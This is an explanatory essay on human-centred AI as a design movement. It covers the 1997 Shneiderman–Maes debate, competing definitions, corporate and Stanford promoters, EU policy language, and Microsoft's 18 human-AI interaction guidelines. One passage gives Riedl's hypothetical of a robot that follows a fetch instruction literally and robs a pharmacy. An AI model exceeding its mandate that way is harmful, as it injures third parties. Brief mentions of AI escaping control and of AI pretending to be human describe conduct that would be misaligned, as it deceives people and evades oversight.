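# Human-centred AI as a design movement: its claims, its promoters and its omissions

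## What human-centred AI means and where it came from

Human-centred AI (HCAI) is an approach to designing AI systems around people's needs and abilities, with the aim of strengthening people rather than replacing them. Designers, academics and technology firms have used the label widely since about 2019, though they do not all mean the same thing by it. An ordinary example of what they are trying to design is an email filter that moves the messages likely to matter to the top of the inbox.

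Older mail software could do something similar with rules. A user wrote "mail from my manager goes in this folder", and the software did so every time. An AI filter uses statistics instead. Its developers train a model on past mail (who sent each message, which words it contained, whether the recipient answered it), and the model then estimates how likely each new message is to matter. This estimate, say 0.8, is called the model's confidence. If the estimates are accurate, about eighty of every hundred messages that score 0.8 will matter, but nobody can tell beforehand which ones.

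Someone then has to set a cut-off. A low one lets newsletters crowd the top of the inbox, while a high one hides a letter from the landlord. More data and a better model reduce both errors but cannot eliminate them, because the model may not distinguish two messages that matter very differently to the reader, and because the reader's life changes in ways that old mail does not show. So part of the design work is deciding how the user finds the landlord's letter when the filter is wrong, whether the user can correct the filter, and whether the user knows that a filter is at work.

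Questions like these are older than AI products. Human-centred design is a method in which designers study users, build prototypes, test them with users and revise them. The international standard on the subject, ISO 9241-210, defines it as an approach to developing systems that aims to make them more usable by focusing on how people use them and applying findings from ergonomics and usability research. Usability here means how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular users can reach particular goals in a particular setting. A team could measure it for the email filter by giving ten people an inbox and timing how long each takes to find a message that the filter has buried.

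Testing with users takes time and money. A cheaper method is heuristic evaluation, in which a few evaluators check an interface against a list of short, general usability rules called heuristics. Jakob Nielsen's ten heuristics are the best known. For the filter, evaluators might ask whether the screen shows what the software has just done and whether the user can undo it.

The word "human-centred" goes back to the same period as these methods. According to *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023), human-centred technology began in the 1980s as a reaction against technology-centred thinking, and treated the human operator as an asset. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), Wei Xu, a human factors researcher who proposed one of the early HCAI frameworks, draws a parallel with early personal computers, which engineers built for experts and everyone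 else struggled to use. Human-centred design, he writes, was the response.

### The 1997 debate

In 1997, Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes held the best-known debate about whether software should wait for instructions or take the initiative. Shneiderman headed the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland, and Maes directed the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Lab. They debated in public in January and again in March, and a magazine printed excerpts as Shneiderman and Maes (1997), *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*.

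Shneiderman advocated direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which the user points at visible objects, acts in small reversible steps and sees the result at once. He showed FilmFinder, which plots films as dots by year and popularity. When the user drags a slider for length or picks a category, the dots thin out within a tenth of a second, and titles appear once fewer than 25 films remain. He then showed the records of 4,700 young offenders in the same kind of display, plotted by age and by the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan. His team mistook some odd lines in the plot for a bug, but they were drug busts, in which groups of youths had come in on the same day on the same charge. He argued that it is hard to see how anyone could program an agent to look for such a pattern, while a person looking at the display can spot it immediately.

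Maes used "software agent" to mean a program that knows a user's habits and interests, takes the initiative, keeps running while the user does something else, and adapts as the user's interests change. She argued that people with too much to do have to delegate. Twenty years earlier, a computer had held only what its user put there, but the web was vast and changed all the time, and most of its new users had no training. One of her group's agents, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. To sell a U2 album, for example, the user set an asking price of $12, a minimum of $9 and a limit of two months, and Kasbah negotiated the sale. Another, the Remembrance Agent, was closer to the email filter. When the user opened a message, it brought up earlier messages from the same person, in case one of them still needed an answer.

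Shneiderman's central objection was about responsibility. He argued that people who can predict what their software will do can answer for the result, while talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" lets everyone pretend that the computer is responsible. Maes replied with the example of taking her car to a mechanic. She tells the mechanic what to fix but not how, and she doesn't mind giving up control over the details as long as the job comes out more or less right and saves her time.

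The most useful exchange began when an audience member asked how either position would fare in a cockpit or a hospital, where time is short and people make mistakes. Maes said that she had deliberately worked on problems where errors do little harm, such as suggesting a dull web page, because it would be very hard to make agents that always do the right thing. Shneiderman said that operators who cannot predict an automatic system tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it could have helped them. The two answers do not really conflict. Maes thought much of the quarrel arose because Shneiderman designed for professionals with well-organised data, while she designed for occasional users of the web. But her approach depends on mistakes doing little harm, which is harder to ensure as agents are given bigger jobs. Today's AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps with little or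 no human input, do much more than negotiate the price of a CD.

By the end, Maes and Shneiderman had moved closer together. In her written statement for the March debate, Maes had predicted that direct manipulation "will have to give way to some form of delegation" (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997, *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation*). On stage she called the two approaches complementary, imagined an agent inside FilmFinder that would highlight promising films, and said that users must never feel out of control. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting adaptive algorithms under the surface, as under the bonnet of a car, provided that the interface stayed predictable. Asked how much autonomous behaviour he would allow, he said that he favoured more automation so long as it preserved users' sense of control and their responsibility. His position in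 2020 was mostly the same.

Shneiderman later used the debate to introduce the movement at the start of his essay *Human-Centered AI* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2021), which describes Maes as "advancing a vision of machine autonomy". Her written statement partly supports this description, since it has agents acting autonomously on users' behalf. But in the debate she said she preferred to avoid the term "autonomous agents", and she spent part of her time on how to keep users in control, so the disagreement was less sharp than the essay suggests.

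### How the label spread

The phrase "human-centred AI" does not come from the debate. *Defining Human-Centered AI* (Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou, 2023) traces it in the research literature back to 1999 and finds that Shneiderman first used it in 2020. A similar phrase had some success in between. In 2017 Josh Lovejoy and Jess Holbrook, designers at Google, published seven steps for product teams under the heading "Human-Centered Machine Learning". In the first step, they warned teams not to expect machine learning to identify which problems to solve. In another, they told teams to weigh the harm of false alarms against the harm of misses, the same trade-off as in setting the email filter's cut-off.

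Researchers also took up "human-centred machine learning". Chancellor (2022), in *Towards Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning*, wrote that scholars and practitioners had struggled to define the term clearly or put it into practice. Her proposals went well beyond interface design and included asking first whether a human-centred machine learning project is an appropriate answer to the problem.

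From 2019 "human-centred AI" became the more common name, as universities and large technology firms adopted it. In July 2022 Schmager and colleagues searched for publications on the subject, found 215 and kept 109 as relevant. About two in three of the papers they reviewed did not define the term.

### Three definitions

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, gave an early definition of human-centred AI in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2019). He called it the perspective that designers must build intelligent systems knowing that these belong to a larger system of people, including users, operators, clients and anyone else nearby. He divided it into a system's ability to understand people and its ability to help people understand it.

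To illustrate the first ability, Riedl imagines a sick person who sends a robot to fetch a prescription as fast as possible. The robot follows the instruction literally and robs the pharmacy, taking the drug from behind the counter without paying, because its owner didn't mention payment. Riedl proposes giving machines the common knowledge that people leave unstated, for instance by training them on stories, in which customers usually pay. The second ability matters when something goes wrong. Riedl argues that non-experts then want to know what happened and how to put it right, and rarely want to inspect the model's inner workings.

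Xu's 2019 definition, quoted by Schmager and colleagues, has three parts. Ethically aligned design avoids discrimination and does not replace people. Human factors design makes AI explainable, comprehensible, useful and usable. The third part, technology that reflects the depth of human intelligence, is now dated. In Xu's 2026 account, the technology corner of the framework includes such things as robustness, security and data quality, but not resemblance to human intelligence. There is still a practical argument for keeping all three parts together. A system may harm people if its designers neglect ethics, people will not adopt it if they neglect human factors, and there is little worth adopting if they neglect the technology.

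Schmager and colleagues found that other researchers use Shneiderman's definition of HCAI more than any other. Under this definition, HCAI concentrates on "amplifying, augmenting, and enhancing human performance" in ways that make systems reliable, safe and trustworthy. In Shneiderman (2020), *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, engineers make a system reliable through testing and audit trails, managers make it safe by building a culture in which staff report failures, and outside bodies such as regulators, auditors and insurers give people grounds to trust it.

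Xu, Shneiderman and Riedl fully agree on little beyond wanting people without technical training to be able to understand the system. Xu and Shneiderman both make strengthening people part of the idea, while Riedl's definition does not mention replacement. They also disagree about how far a machine should be like a person. Riedl wants it to model human beliefs and norms, though he adds that it need not think like a human. Xu's 2026 account allows AI to be a collaborator as well as a tool, under human leadership. Shneiderman flatly denies that computers are teammates, and in 1997 he was already saying that conversation between people is a poor model for an interface. A designer deciding whether to give the email filter a name and a chatty manner would get different advice depending on which account they followed.

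Other definitions focus on society rather than the user. *On some Foundational Aspects of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports Dignum and Dignum's view that the change is towards AI that operates with an awareness of its social environment. In *What Is Human-Centered about Human-Centered AI?*, Capel and Brereton (2023) mapped research labelled human-centred AI or human-centred machine learning. They found established clusters of work, two emerging areas that they call Interaction with AI and Ethical AI, and considerable ambiguity about what the term means. They responded with a new definition. Schmager and colleagues also proposed one, based on augmentation and control, and Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou (2025) offered another in a later review.

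### Four claims

Underneath the definitions, four claims come up again and again, and they are easier to examine than the label is.

One idea in human-centred AI is that design should start from a human need rather than a technical possibility. Shneiderman's 2021 essay illustrates this with an older person's dirty dishes. Conventional AI might lead to a robot that carries plates to the dishwasher. He would rather put a small dishwasher in or beside the dining table, so that the person can slide the plates in without waiting for a machine. The example is a good illustration of putting the need before the technology, but he offers no study of what older people want, which is where human-centred design is supposed to begin.

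Advocates of human-centred AI also claim that AI should strengthen people and not replace them. Xu writes that AI systems should "serve, augment, and empower humans rather than harm or replace them", and Shneiderman writes that the goal is to "amplify, rather than erode, human agency". Whether a design does this depends on which people are considered. One of Shneiderman's model designs in 2020 is the elevator, with buttons that light up, a display that shows the floor and an override for firefighters. This design gave passengers control, but it also replaced the human operator, as he mentions in passing, and so eliminated a job.

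Shneiderman is the main source of the claim that high automation can go with high human control. His two-dimensional framework treats them as separate quantities, whereas engineers had long placed them on a single scale, where more of one meant less of the other. The camera is his clearest example. During the March 1997 debate, a colleague took photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, but almost none were usable because the colleague did not know that it focused on a small area in the centre. In the 2020 paper, the phone camera still sometimes focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, but the user can see the picture beforehand and touch the right spot, and so has more control even though more of the process is automated.

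The last claim is that good design earns trust that the system deserves. Shneiderman prefers the word "trustworthy" because people sometimes trust systems that don't deserve it. Riedl, more loosely, expects explanations to give people a greater sense of trust and make them more willing to keep using AI. Increasing trust is a different goal from making sure it is deserved. The claim requires calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how likely the system is to be right. Someone with well-calibrated trust in the email filter relies on it most days but still looks through the rest of the inbox when expecting a letter from the landlord. An explanation that merely made the same person feel comfortable could stop them from looking.

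The first two claims are mostly about what designers ought to do. The claims about control and trust are also predictions about what happens when they do it, and experiments can test them. Shneiderman's 2020 case for them rests largely on worked examples such as elevators, thermostats and cameras, and he lists objective measures of control and autonomy as future research.

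## Who promotes the label, and why

### Technology firms

Lovejoy and Holbrook's seven steps came out as Google was setting up a team to work on the subject. On 10 July 2017 the company launched the People + AI Research initiative (PAIR) to study and redesign how people interact with AI. In *PAIR*, its founders Wattenberg and Viégas (2017) wrote that AI could be more useful "if we build systems with people in mind" from the start. They planned work for engineers, professionals such as doctors and farmers, and everyday users. On the same day they released two free tools, Facets Overview and Facets Dive, which let engineers inspect the data a model learns from and find mistakes in it.

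PAIR's main publication under the label is Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019). The first edition came out in May 2019 and was for user experience professionals and product managers who wanted to follow "a human-centered approach to AI". The team revised it in May 2021, and the current edition is newer still. At its 2024 developer conference, Google used the "recently updated" guidebook to teach generative AI design in a session called *People-centered AI*. Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025) reproduces five principles from the guidebook, the first of which is about deciding when a user would want to hand a task to the AI.

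Google pays for all this, and some of the benefits to the company are on record. Holbrook, by then one of PAIR's leads, told Google Design, the company's own design publication, that products struggle when they meet no real human need. Dixon and Terry (2023), in *Responsible AI at Google Research*, reported that PAIR's work on prompts had gone into a Google product, MakerSuite, a tool for building prototypes with language models.

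PAIR's home page was still up in June 2026, but it is unclear which part of Google the team now belongs to. In 2023 it was part of a responsible AI group inside Google Research. Google's *Building for our AI future* says the company moved Research's responsible AI teams to DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, in April 2024. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people was leaving DeepMind for the department that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees worried that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models. Neither announcement names PAIR.

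Microsoft applied the label to its 18 guidelines in March 2019, when Vorvoreanu, Amershi and Collisson (2019) presented them in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* as best practices for "human-centered AI design". Their stated reason was that classic interface advice still holds, but AI makes some of it harder to follow. For instance, designers have long tried to make software consistent, but an AI feature may change as it learns. They also gave a more commercial reason, warning that over-promising "can hurt perceptions of the AI service". Their post illustrates the guidelines with Microsoft's own products, including PowerPoint, Word and Excel, so it also provides modest publicity for the company.

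In the summer of 2021 Microsoft put the guidelines into a larger package, the Human-AI eXperience (HAX) Toolkit. MSPoweruser reported at the time that it included a workbook to help teams decide which guidelines to tackle first and a searchable library of design patterns. *Microsoft Releases Toolkit on Designing AI for Humans* (Ehrlich, 2021) described the toolkit as guidance for companies that want to develop human-centred AI. Microsoft's website for it, *HAX Toolkit*, was still running in August 2026.

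IBM and Apple have done less to spread the label. In *The rulebook for designing AI experiences*, the designer Czerna (2026) compares IBM's guidelines with those of Microsoft and Google. IBM has also promoted the label by funding a university institute with "human-centered" in its name. Apple includes its advice on machine learning in its Human Interface Guidelines, the general rulebook for people who make apps for its devices.

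### Stanford HAI

Fei-Fei Li, James Landay and Chris Manning, all computer scientists, founded the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) in 2019 with John Etchemendy, a former provost of the university. Interface design is a small part of what it does. The institute publishes the AI Index, an annual survey of the field, runs a boot camp on AI for policymakers in Congress, sells courses to executives and gives research grants.

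In May 2026, Stanford University announced that HAI would absorb the university's data science initiative and keep the HAI name (*Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute*, 2026). Landay directs the combined institute. Li co-chairs its advisory council and has a new post advising Stanford's president on AI. HAI brought more than 400 scholars and $60 million in cumulative grant funding to the merger, and the data science side brought a computing cluster. One of the institute's three purposes is now to advance AI and data science for discovery in every field, and the university's examples include astronomers who use machine learning to find planets. Such research is worthwhile but has little to do with human-centred design. According to the same announcement, Landay was still "working to define" what human-centred AI means in practice seven years after HAI's founding.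 The definition he gives on Stanford HAI's website requires designing for the user, the community and the broader society at once.

Private donors have paid for much of this, and Stanford credits them with funding professorships, fellowships and research grants. Schema Knowledgebase's *Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI)*, an unofficial directory, names the Denning family, Reid Hoffman and Michelle Yee, and Dalio Philanthropies as donors. Stanford HAI's *2020 Annual Report* (2021) lists Amazon Web Services and IBM as founding corporate members, and records that the institute distributed $2 million in Amazon cloud credits across the campus.

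Stanford HAI's price lists give the clearest evidence that companies are buying influence over which questions researchers study, more than ownership of the results. According to *HAI Founding Members Program*, a founding member pays $5 million a year for three years. Each year it can direct $1.155 million, about 23% of the fee, to research and other activities at Stanford that match its priorities. Smaller memberships work similarly. In November 2026 the institute's page for companies, *Industry*, offered tiers at $1 million, $350,000 and $75,000 a year. Members at the $1 million tier direct $550,000, see results early and "help shape the problems that keep academic work grounded". Under the programme's terms, the results are shared with all members and the public, and the institute intends any software to be open source.

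Some members have explained what they gain. In the founding members' brochure, Chintan Mehta of the bank Wells Fargo credits the programme with helping it "reach a better product market fit". Jeffrey Welser of IBM values the chance for his researchers to work with faculty and students. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, instead cites HAI's importance to "an inclusive AI future". These endorsements appear in sales material and are predictably positive, but Mehta is open about the commercial benefit.

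An earlier brochure, Stanford HAI's *HAI Corporate Affiliate Program* (2022), was even franker. It told companies that digital disruption had wiped out 52% of the Fortune 500 between 2000 and 2014, and that one Fortune 500 company could gain $1.4 billion a year from "AI-led transformation". The second figure comes from an article that *Fortune* produced with C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses. Membership cost $1 million a year. The brochure makes a conventional case for buying AI before a competitor does, and that case would work just as well without the words "human-centered".

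### Individual advocates and consultancies

Shneiderman is the most persistent individual promoter. Besides his papers, he has written a book, *Human-Centered AI* (Oxford University Press, 2022), and he runs a free Google Group mailing list on the subject. In March 2026 he sent out the *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2026), which combines an account of his own conference keynote with research news and a government funding call.

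The note also continues the 1997 debate. Shneiderman complains that the term "agent" makes computers seem human, and he proposes a control panel for ChatGPT that would show the goals, styles and tones a user can ask for. He writes that ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles and that most people do not know they exist. He includes a good objection from Chirag Shah, a researcher on information seeking. Shah accepts that AI is strictly a tool, but points out that a hammer does not change what its users believe they know or reduce their motivation to learn. Shah thought Shneiderman's word for AI, "supertool", captured this difference.

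*Six Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Grand Challenges* (Ozmen Garibay, Winslow and colleagues, 2023) is the closest the movement has to a joint manifesto, and Shneiderman and Wei Xu both took part in it. It calls for AI that serves well-being, is responsible, respects privacy, follows human-centred design, allows for governance and oversight, and respects the limits of human cognition. The paper presents these challenges as the consensus of 26 experts. The organisers recruited volunteers through professional networks, collected their views by questionnaire and settled the final six at a closed online meeting in July 2021. That is a reasonable way to write a research agenda, but the consensus is among people who already supported the idea. Ozmen Garibay and colleagues concede that widespread adoption "remains forthcoming".

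Most of the 26 worked at universities. Academics who promote a term can expect citations, invitations and grants if it catches on. This is an inference from how academic careers work, and it applies equally to critics of human-centred AI. Shneiderman had held much the same views for over twenty years before the label brought him a new audience, which suggests that he was motivated more by conviction than by opportunity.

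Consulting firms have a more direct interest. Accenture became the first member of Stanford HAI's corporate affiliate programme in December 2022 (Stanford HAI, 2022), and PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, joined in July 2024 (Stanford HAI, 2024). These firms advise other companies on adopting AI, so an affiliation with the institute is useful to show clients, although neither announcement is evidence that they joined for that reason.

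The design handbook Lingua Franca's *What is Human-Centered AI?* explicitly describes a "human-centered AI movement". It argues that the AI industry declares success before anyone has used the product, then blames users for the problems, and it proposes giving designers, anthropologists, psychologists and lawyers a say in development. This criticism may well be right, but one would expect it from designers, since the proposed remedy is to hire more of them. The same incentive is plainer in training, where the seller defines the skill that the customer lacks. Stanford HAI is a training firm in this respect, and it gave each of its 2022 affiliates a seat in every executive course.

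### "Human-centric" in law and policy

Officials mostly say "human-centric". The European Commission set up an expert group on AI in June 2018, which delivered its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019. The Commission describes the guidelines as a "human-centric approach" with seven requirements for trustworthy systems. In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles that included one on "human-centred values and fairness".

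The main legal example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Its stated purpose, in Article 1, is to improve the EU's internal market and "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act's list of definitions does not include "human-centric".

By then the meaning had shifted in at least two ways. To a designer, the human at the centre is usually the user, whom a team can interview and watch. The Act also protects people who never touch the system, such as a loan applicant whose bank uses AI to score applications, which is an improvement on a good deal of design guidance. The designers' method has also mostly disappeared, since the Act's stated purpose does not require anyone to study users or test prototypes. The Act comes closest to the designers' meaning where it requires providers of high-risk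 systems to build them, interface included, so that people can oversee them.

The other shift is that the Act, although it bans some uses of AI, has the stated aim of increasing the "uptake" of human-centric AI in Europe. A team that practises human-centred design may find that people do not need an AI product, and Chancellor wanted researchers to ask first whether they do.

Much of the European text comes from the language of human rights, so it would oversimplify to say that officials took the word from designers. Still, some of the same companies were involved. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 company representatives among the group's 52 experts, including people from Google and IBM. Lobbying associations brought the industry total to 26, half the group. The group had four specialists in ethics.

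One of them was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. He told Klöver and Fanta that he and a colleague from the online retailer Zalando had the job of drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that pretend not to be AI. Industry members then pressed to remove the term "red lines", and the final text refers to "tensions" to be weighed. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC gave a similar account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby DIGITALEUROPE, as a leading opponent of the term. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on that. In *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), a statement DIGITALEUROPE issued the day the final text was published, she praised the result as the work of a "very diverse"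 group.

At least one cut came from academics rather than industry. Metzinger also wanted a section on long-term risks, such as AI that becomes conscious or escapes control, but Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw unless it was removed.

### The charge of reputation management

Metzinger concluded from the experience that talk of trustworthy AI is a way of "using ethics debates as elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy", as he wrote in an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. Times Higher Education reported that he also accused technology firms of cultivating ethical debate to delay regulation, which he called "ethics washing". Yet in the *Expert commentary* excerpt he judged the guidelines the best in the world on their subject.

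Later events support only part of his charge. Companies did help to soften the 2019 text, but the binding law that followed restored some of the red lines. The AI Act bans social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places and requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. It does not cover military uses, including autonomous weapons. If the companies hoped that a debate about ethics would prevent regulation, they failed, though the debate may have delayed it.

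The best documented case involving the label itself is an email Li wrote in September 2017, when she was head scientist at Google Cloud. Google had just won work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to help analysts recognise objects in drone footage. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) published parts of an exchange in which managers discussed whether to announce the contract. Li warned that the press would seize on any link between Google and AI weapons. She wrote that she and the head of Google Cloud had "been talking about Humanistic AI for enterprise", and added, "I'd be super careful to protect these very positive images."

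Google kept the contract quiet until reporters revealed it in March 2018. Google Cloud's chief executive then told staff it was worth only $9 million. In the emails, Google's share was $15 million over 18 months, in a programme the sales team expected to grow to $250 million a year. Thousands of employees signed a petition and about a dozen resigned, and that summer Google announced it would not renew the contract. By March 2019, it seemed to be hedging on whether it would end its involvement in the project completely (The Intercept, 2019).

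The email shows that Li, then a senior figure at the company, saw a closely related label as an image worth protecting when the company's conduct threatened it. She co-founded Stanford HAI about eighteen months later, which makes the episode hard to ignore. The email doesn't show that she thought the idea was only an image, or that anyone set up PAIR or Stanford HAI to improve a reputation. Critics infer that wider claim from who pays and who benefits. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the same facts would fit a company that wanted better products and welcomed the good publicity.

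The promoters' best reply is the material they have published. A team can use Facets to find errors in its data, or the HAX workbook to plan a feature, whatever Google's or Microsoft's motives were. Some of the material is also unflattering. PAIR has published an interactive essay on how models can be very confident and completely wrong. Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, several of them Google employees, studied the Google guidebook in *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (2023), and began by admitting that little research had looked at whether and how people use such guides. In a July 2026 report for Stanford HAI's industry readers, Landay and co-authors complain that the usual measures of language models reveal little about whether the models benefit anyone.

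There is a limit to how unflattering such work can be. In late 2020 Google managers objected to a paper on the risks of large language models by Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, and others. According to Gebru, her manager read out criticism that the paper treated its topics casually and was too bleak. She left within weeks. Google said she had resigned, but she said the company had fired her. The paper was published anyway, but researchers who stayed could see that the dispute had ended her time at Google.

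Project Maven also shows a weakness in the reply. In October 2017 a Google Cloud team visited an air force base in California to meet the analysts who would use the software, and arranged for them to be its main testers from June 2018. Google's engineers kept working with the military to improve the product, including its user interface. This was human-centred design, and the team seems to have done it conscientiously. The employees who protested objected to Google building the software at all, not to its interface.

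## How the guidelines were written, tested and used

### From 168 recommendations to 18 rules

Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) presented the full account of Microsoft's guidelines, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, at a research conference that May. They had gathered recommendations from industry guidelines inside and outside the company, about twenty years of academic papers, and articles for designers, including the seven steps that Lovejoy and Holbrook had published at Google. They also compared the industry advice with a sample of AI products and with customers' reviews and bug reports, and ended up with 168 recommendations, many of them near-duplicates.

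Three members of the team sorted these into 35 concepts and then discarded 15. They dropped "build trust" because it was too vague to design for directly, "establish that the bot is not human" because it applied to only one kind of AI product, and "display output effectively" because it applied to all software. Each of the remaining 20 became a draft rule.

Leaving out "build trust" was a good decision. In Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*, Vorvoreanu explains that the team wanted rules that were "specific and observable at the UI level", meaning that someone could check them by looking at the screen. Trust can't be checked that way, and designers shouldn't try to build trust in a product that doesn't deserve it. Leaving out bots looks worse today, because chatbots have become one of the main ways people use AI and the EU's AI Act now requires them to disclose that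 they are machines. It made more sense at the time, since Microsoft had published a separate list of rules for chatbots in November 2018.

Eleven members of the team then tested the 20 draft rules in a modified heuristic evaluation. They spent an hour looking through AI products of their choice, 13 in all, for places where a product followed or broke each rule. The team merged rules that overlapped. It merged "Informing the user when to take control" and "fallback to a human where appropriate" into a more general rule about uncertainty, because it found few examples of either and decided that the general rule covered them.

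The team also dropped rules that take effect inside the model. One was to "explore vs. exploit in moderation". A music service, for example, would balance playing something new to find out whether the listener likes it (exploring) with playing what it predicts the listener will like (exploiting). Another rule told designers to make a system especially conservative at the beginning. The team thought both rules important, but a person looking at the screen cannot tell whether designers have followed them. For the same reason, the team left out a principle from a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz, one of its members, that a system should choose its action by weighing costs, benefits and uncertainty.

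That last omission matters because a team decides on the email filter's cut-off by weighing costs against benefits. The Microsoft guidelines cover what the user sees before and after the filter buries a message, but contain no advice on where to set the cut-off.

Finally, the team gave the rules a common form. Each begins with a verb and is about three to ten words long. The team also tried to avoid conjunctions such as "and", so that an evaluator could judge whether a product follows a rule, although rule 14 still contains one. For this reason, the team split one draft rule about calling up, correcting and dismissing the AI into three. The final list has 18 rules, grouped into four stages of use. The right-hand column below applies each rule to the email filter.

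| When | Rule | In an email filter |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 1. Make clear what the system can do | A note explains that the filter moves likely important mail to the top |
| | 2. Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | The note adds that the filter will miss some important messages |
| During use | 3. Time services based on context | No alerts about minor mail during a meeting |
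| | 4. Show contextually relevant information | The train ticket rises to the top on the day of the journey |
| | 5. Match relevant social norms | The lower part of the inbox has the label "other", not "worthless" |
| | 6. Mitigate social biases | Mail from people with foreign names does not sink |
| When wrong | 7. Support efficient invocation | A button sorts the inbox on request |
| | 8. Support efficient dismissal | One click puts the inbox back in date order |
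| | 9. Support efficient correction | The user can drag a buried message to the top |
| | 10. Scope services when in doubt | Messages with middling scores stay where they are |
| | 11. Make clear why the system did what it did | A label reads "you usually answer this sender" |
| Over time | 12. Remember recent interactions | A reply to this morning's message goes to the top |
| | 13. Learn from user behavior | Newsletters that the user never opens gradually sink |
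| | 14. Update and adapt cautiously | The order of the inbox does not change overnight |
| | 15. Encourage granular feedback | Each message has an "important" marker to click |
| | 16. Convey the consequences of user actions | After a click, a line says that this sender will now rank higher |
| | 17. Provide global controls | A setting turns the filter off |
| | 18. Notify users about changes | A notice announces a new version of the filter |

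Microsoft warned designers not to use the list as a simple checklist, because the rules can conflict. For example, a complex model that keeps learning from the user (rule 13) makes it harder to tell the user what any one click will do (rule 16).

### What the 2019 study tested

To test the rules, the team recruited 49 people with at least a year's experience of working in or studying human-computer interaction. Each looked for places where one AI feature in a familiar product followed or broke each rule. The team chose 20 popular products from US rankings, two in each of ten categories such as web search, navigation and voice assistants. Two of the 20 were Microsoft's own. Participants had a week to do about an hour's work and received a gift card worth $50 to $70.

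After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, Amershi and colleagues counted 785 examples. The product followed the rule in 313 of them and broke it in 277. Another 89 were neutral, and in 106 the participant judged that the rule did not apply. Five participants examined real versions of the email filter, the importance filters in two email products. One participant credited a product for a help page that told users the filter would improve with use, which implied that it would make mistakes. Another complained that a product listed the factors that affected its ranking but did not explain whether they all counted equally.

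Products tended to follow rule 1, on what the system can do, and to break rule 2, on how well it works, including how often it fails. They also often broke rule 11, on explaining what the system did, and rule 17, on global controls. A participant looking at a shop's recommendations asked, "Is it trying to sell me stuff I do not need?" Some companies have a reason not to explain their systems. For example, if a search engine explained its rankings, website owners could use the explanation to push their pages up.

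Guidelines 5 and 6, on social norms and social biases, were the least clear. One participant wrote that a navigation app could not be biased "unless users are biased against fastest route". Another noticed that a navigation app had no setting for walking speed, as if everyone were healthy. The team concluded that spotting such problems may require a varied group of evaluators.

After the study, the researchers reworded nine rules and asked eleven experts from the same company to compare the old and new versions. The experts preferred the new wording for every rule but one, though five of them still found rules 1 and 2 hard to tell apart.

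These results show that designers can understand most of the rules and recognise them in a wide range of products. The study did not test whether following a rule helps the person using the product. Its participants were professionals inspecting a feature, and nobody measured whether users made fewer mistakes or trusted the right answers. The 277 violations came from some of the most popular products in the United States, so breaking the rules does not prevent success, although a product can be popular for many other reasons. Seven of the 18 rules also concern behaviour over time, which is hard to judge in an hour, as some participants said.

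Recruitment was also narrow, since the team found its participants through internal mailing lists at one large company. It counted eleven of them, interns from various universities, as outsiders. Amershi and colleagues reply that company values are unlikely to affect whether someone finds a sentence clear, and that most participants would have learned some of their trade elsewhere. This is a fair answer about clarity, but it is less convincing on whether these are the right 18 rules, because giving participants 18 rules and asking for examples of each is not a good way to find rules that are missing.

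Microsoft now describes the rules as "evidence-based best practices" on its toolkit's website. Much of that evidence must come from the older research behind the individual rules, because the 2019 study did not supply it.

### Surveys about imaginary products

Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) later surveyed ordinary users in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, running one survey for each of the 18 rules. Three of the four authors were at Microsoft. They took the rules' effectiveness as settled by earlier research and studied how each rule affects what people prefer and how they feel about a product.

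In a factorial survey, people read short descriptions in which the researchers vary a few details. Here each participant read about two imaginary office products, Kelso and Ione, one that followed the rule being tested and one that broke it. For rule 1, both products could coach a user rehearsing a presentation. One listed what it would comment on, such as speaking speed and filler words like "um". The other stated only that it would help improve the user's style. Some participants read that the products worked well most of the time, and others that they worked well only sometimes. Everyone rated both products on trust, control, usefulness and other measures, then chose between them.

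The researchers paid 1,300 people in the United States to participate through a website for small online jobs. Two surveys failed, and the researchers excluded people who had not read carefully, which left 1,043 participants. Of these, 87% preferred the product that followed the rule. The figure ranged from 61% for rule 4 to 98% for rule 11, but these figures do not rank the rules because the surveys described different products and situations.

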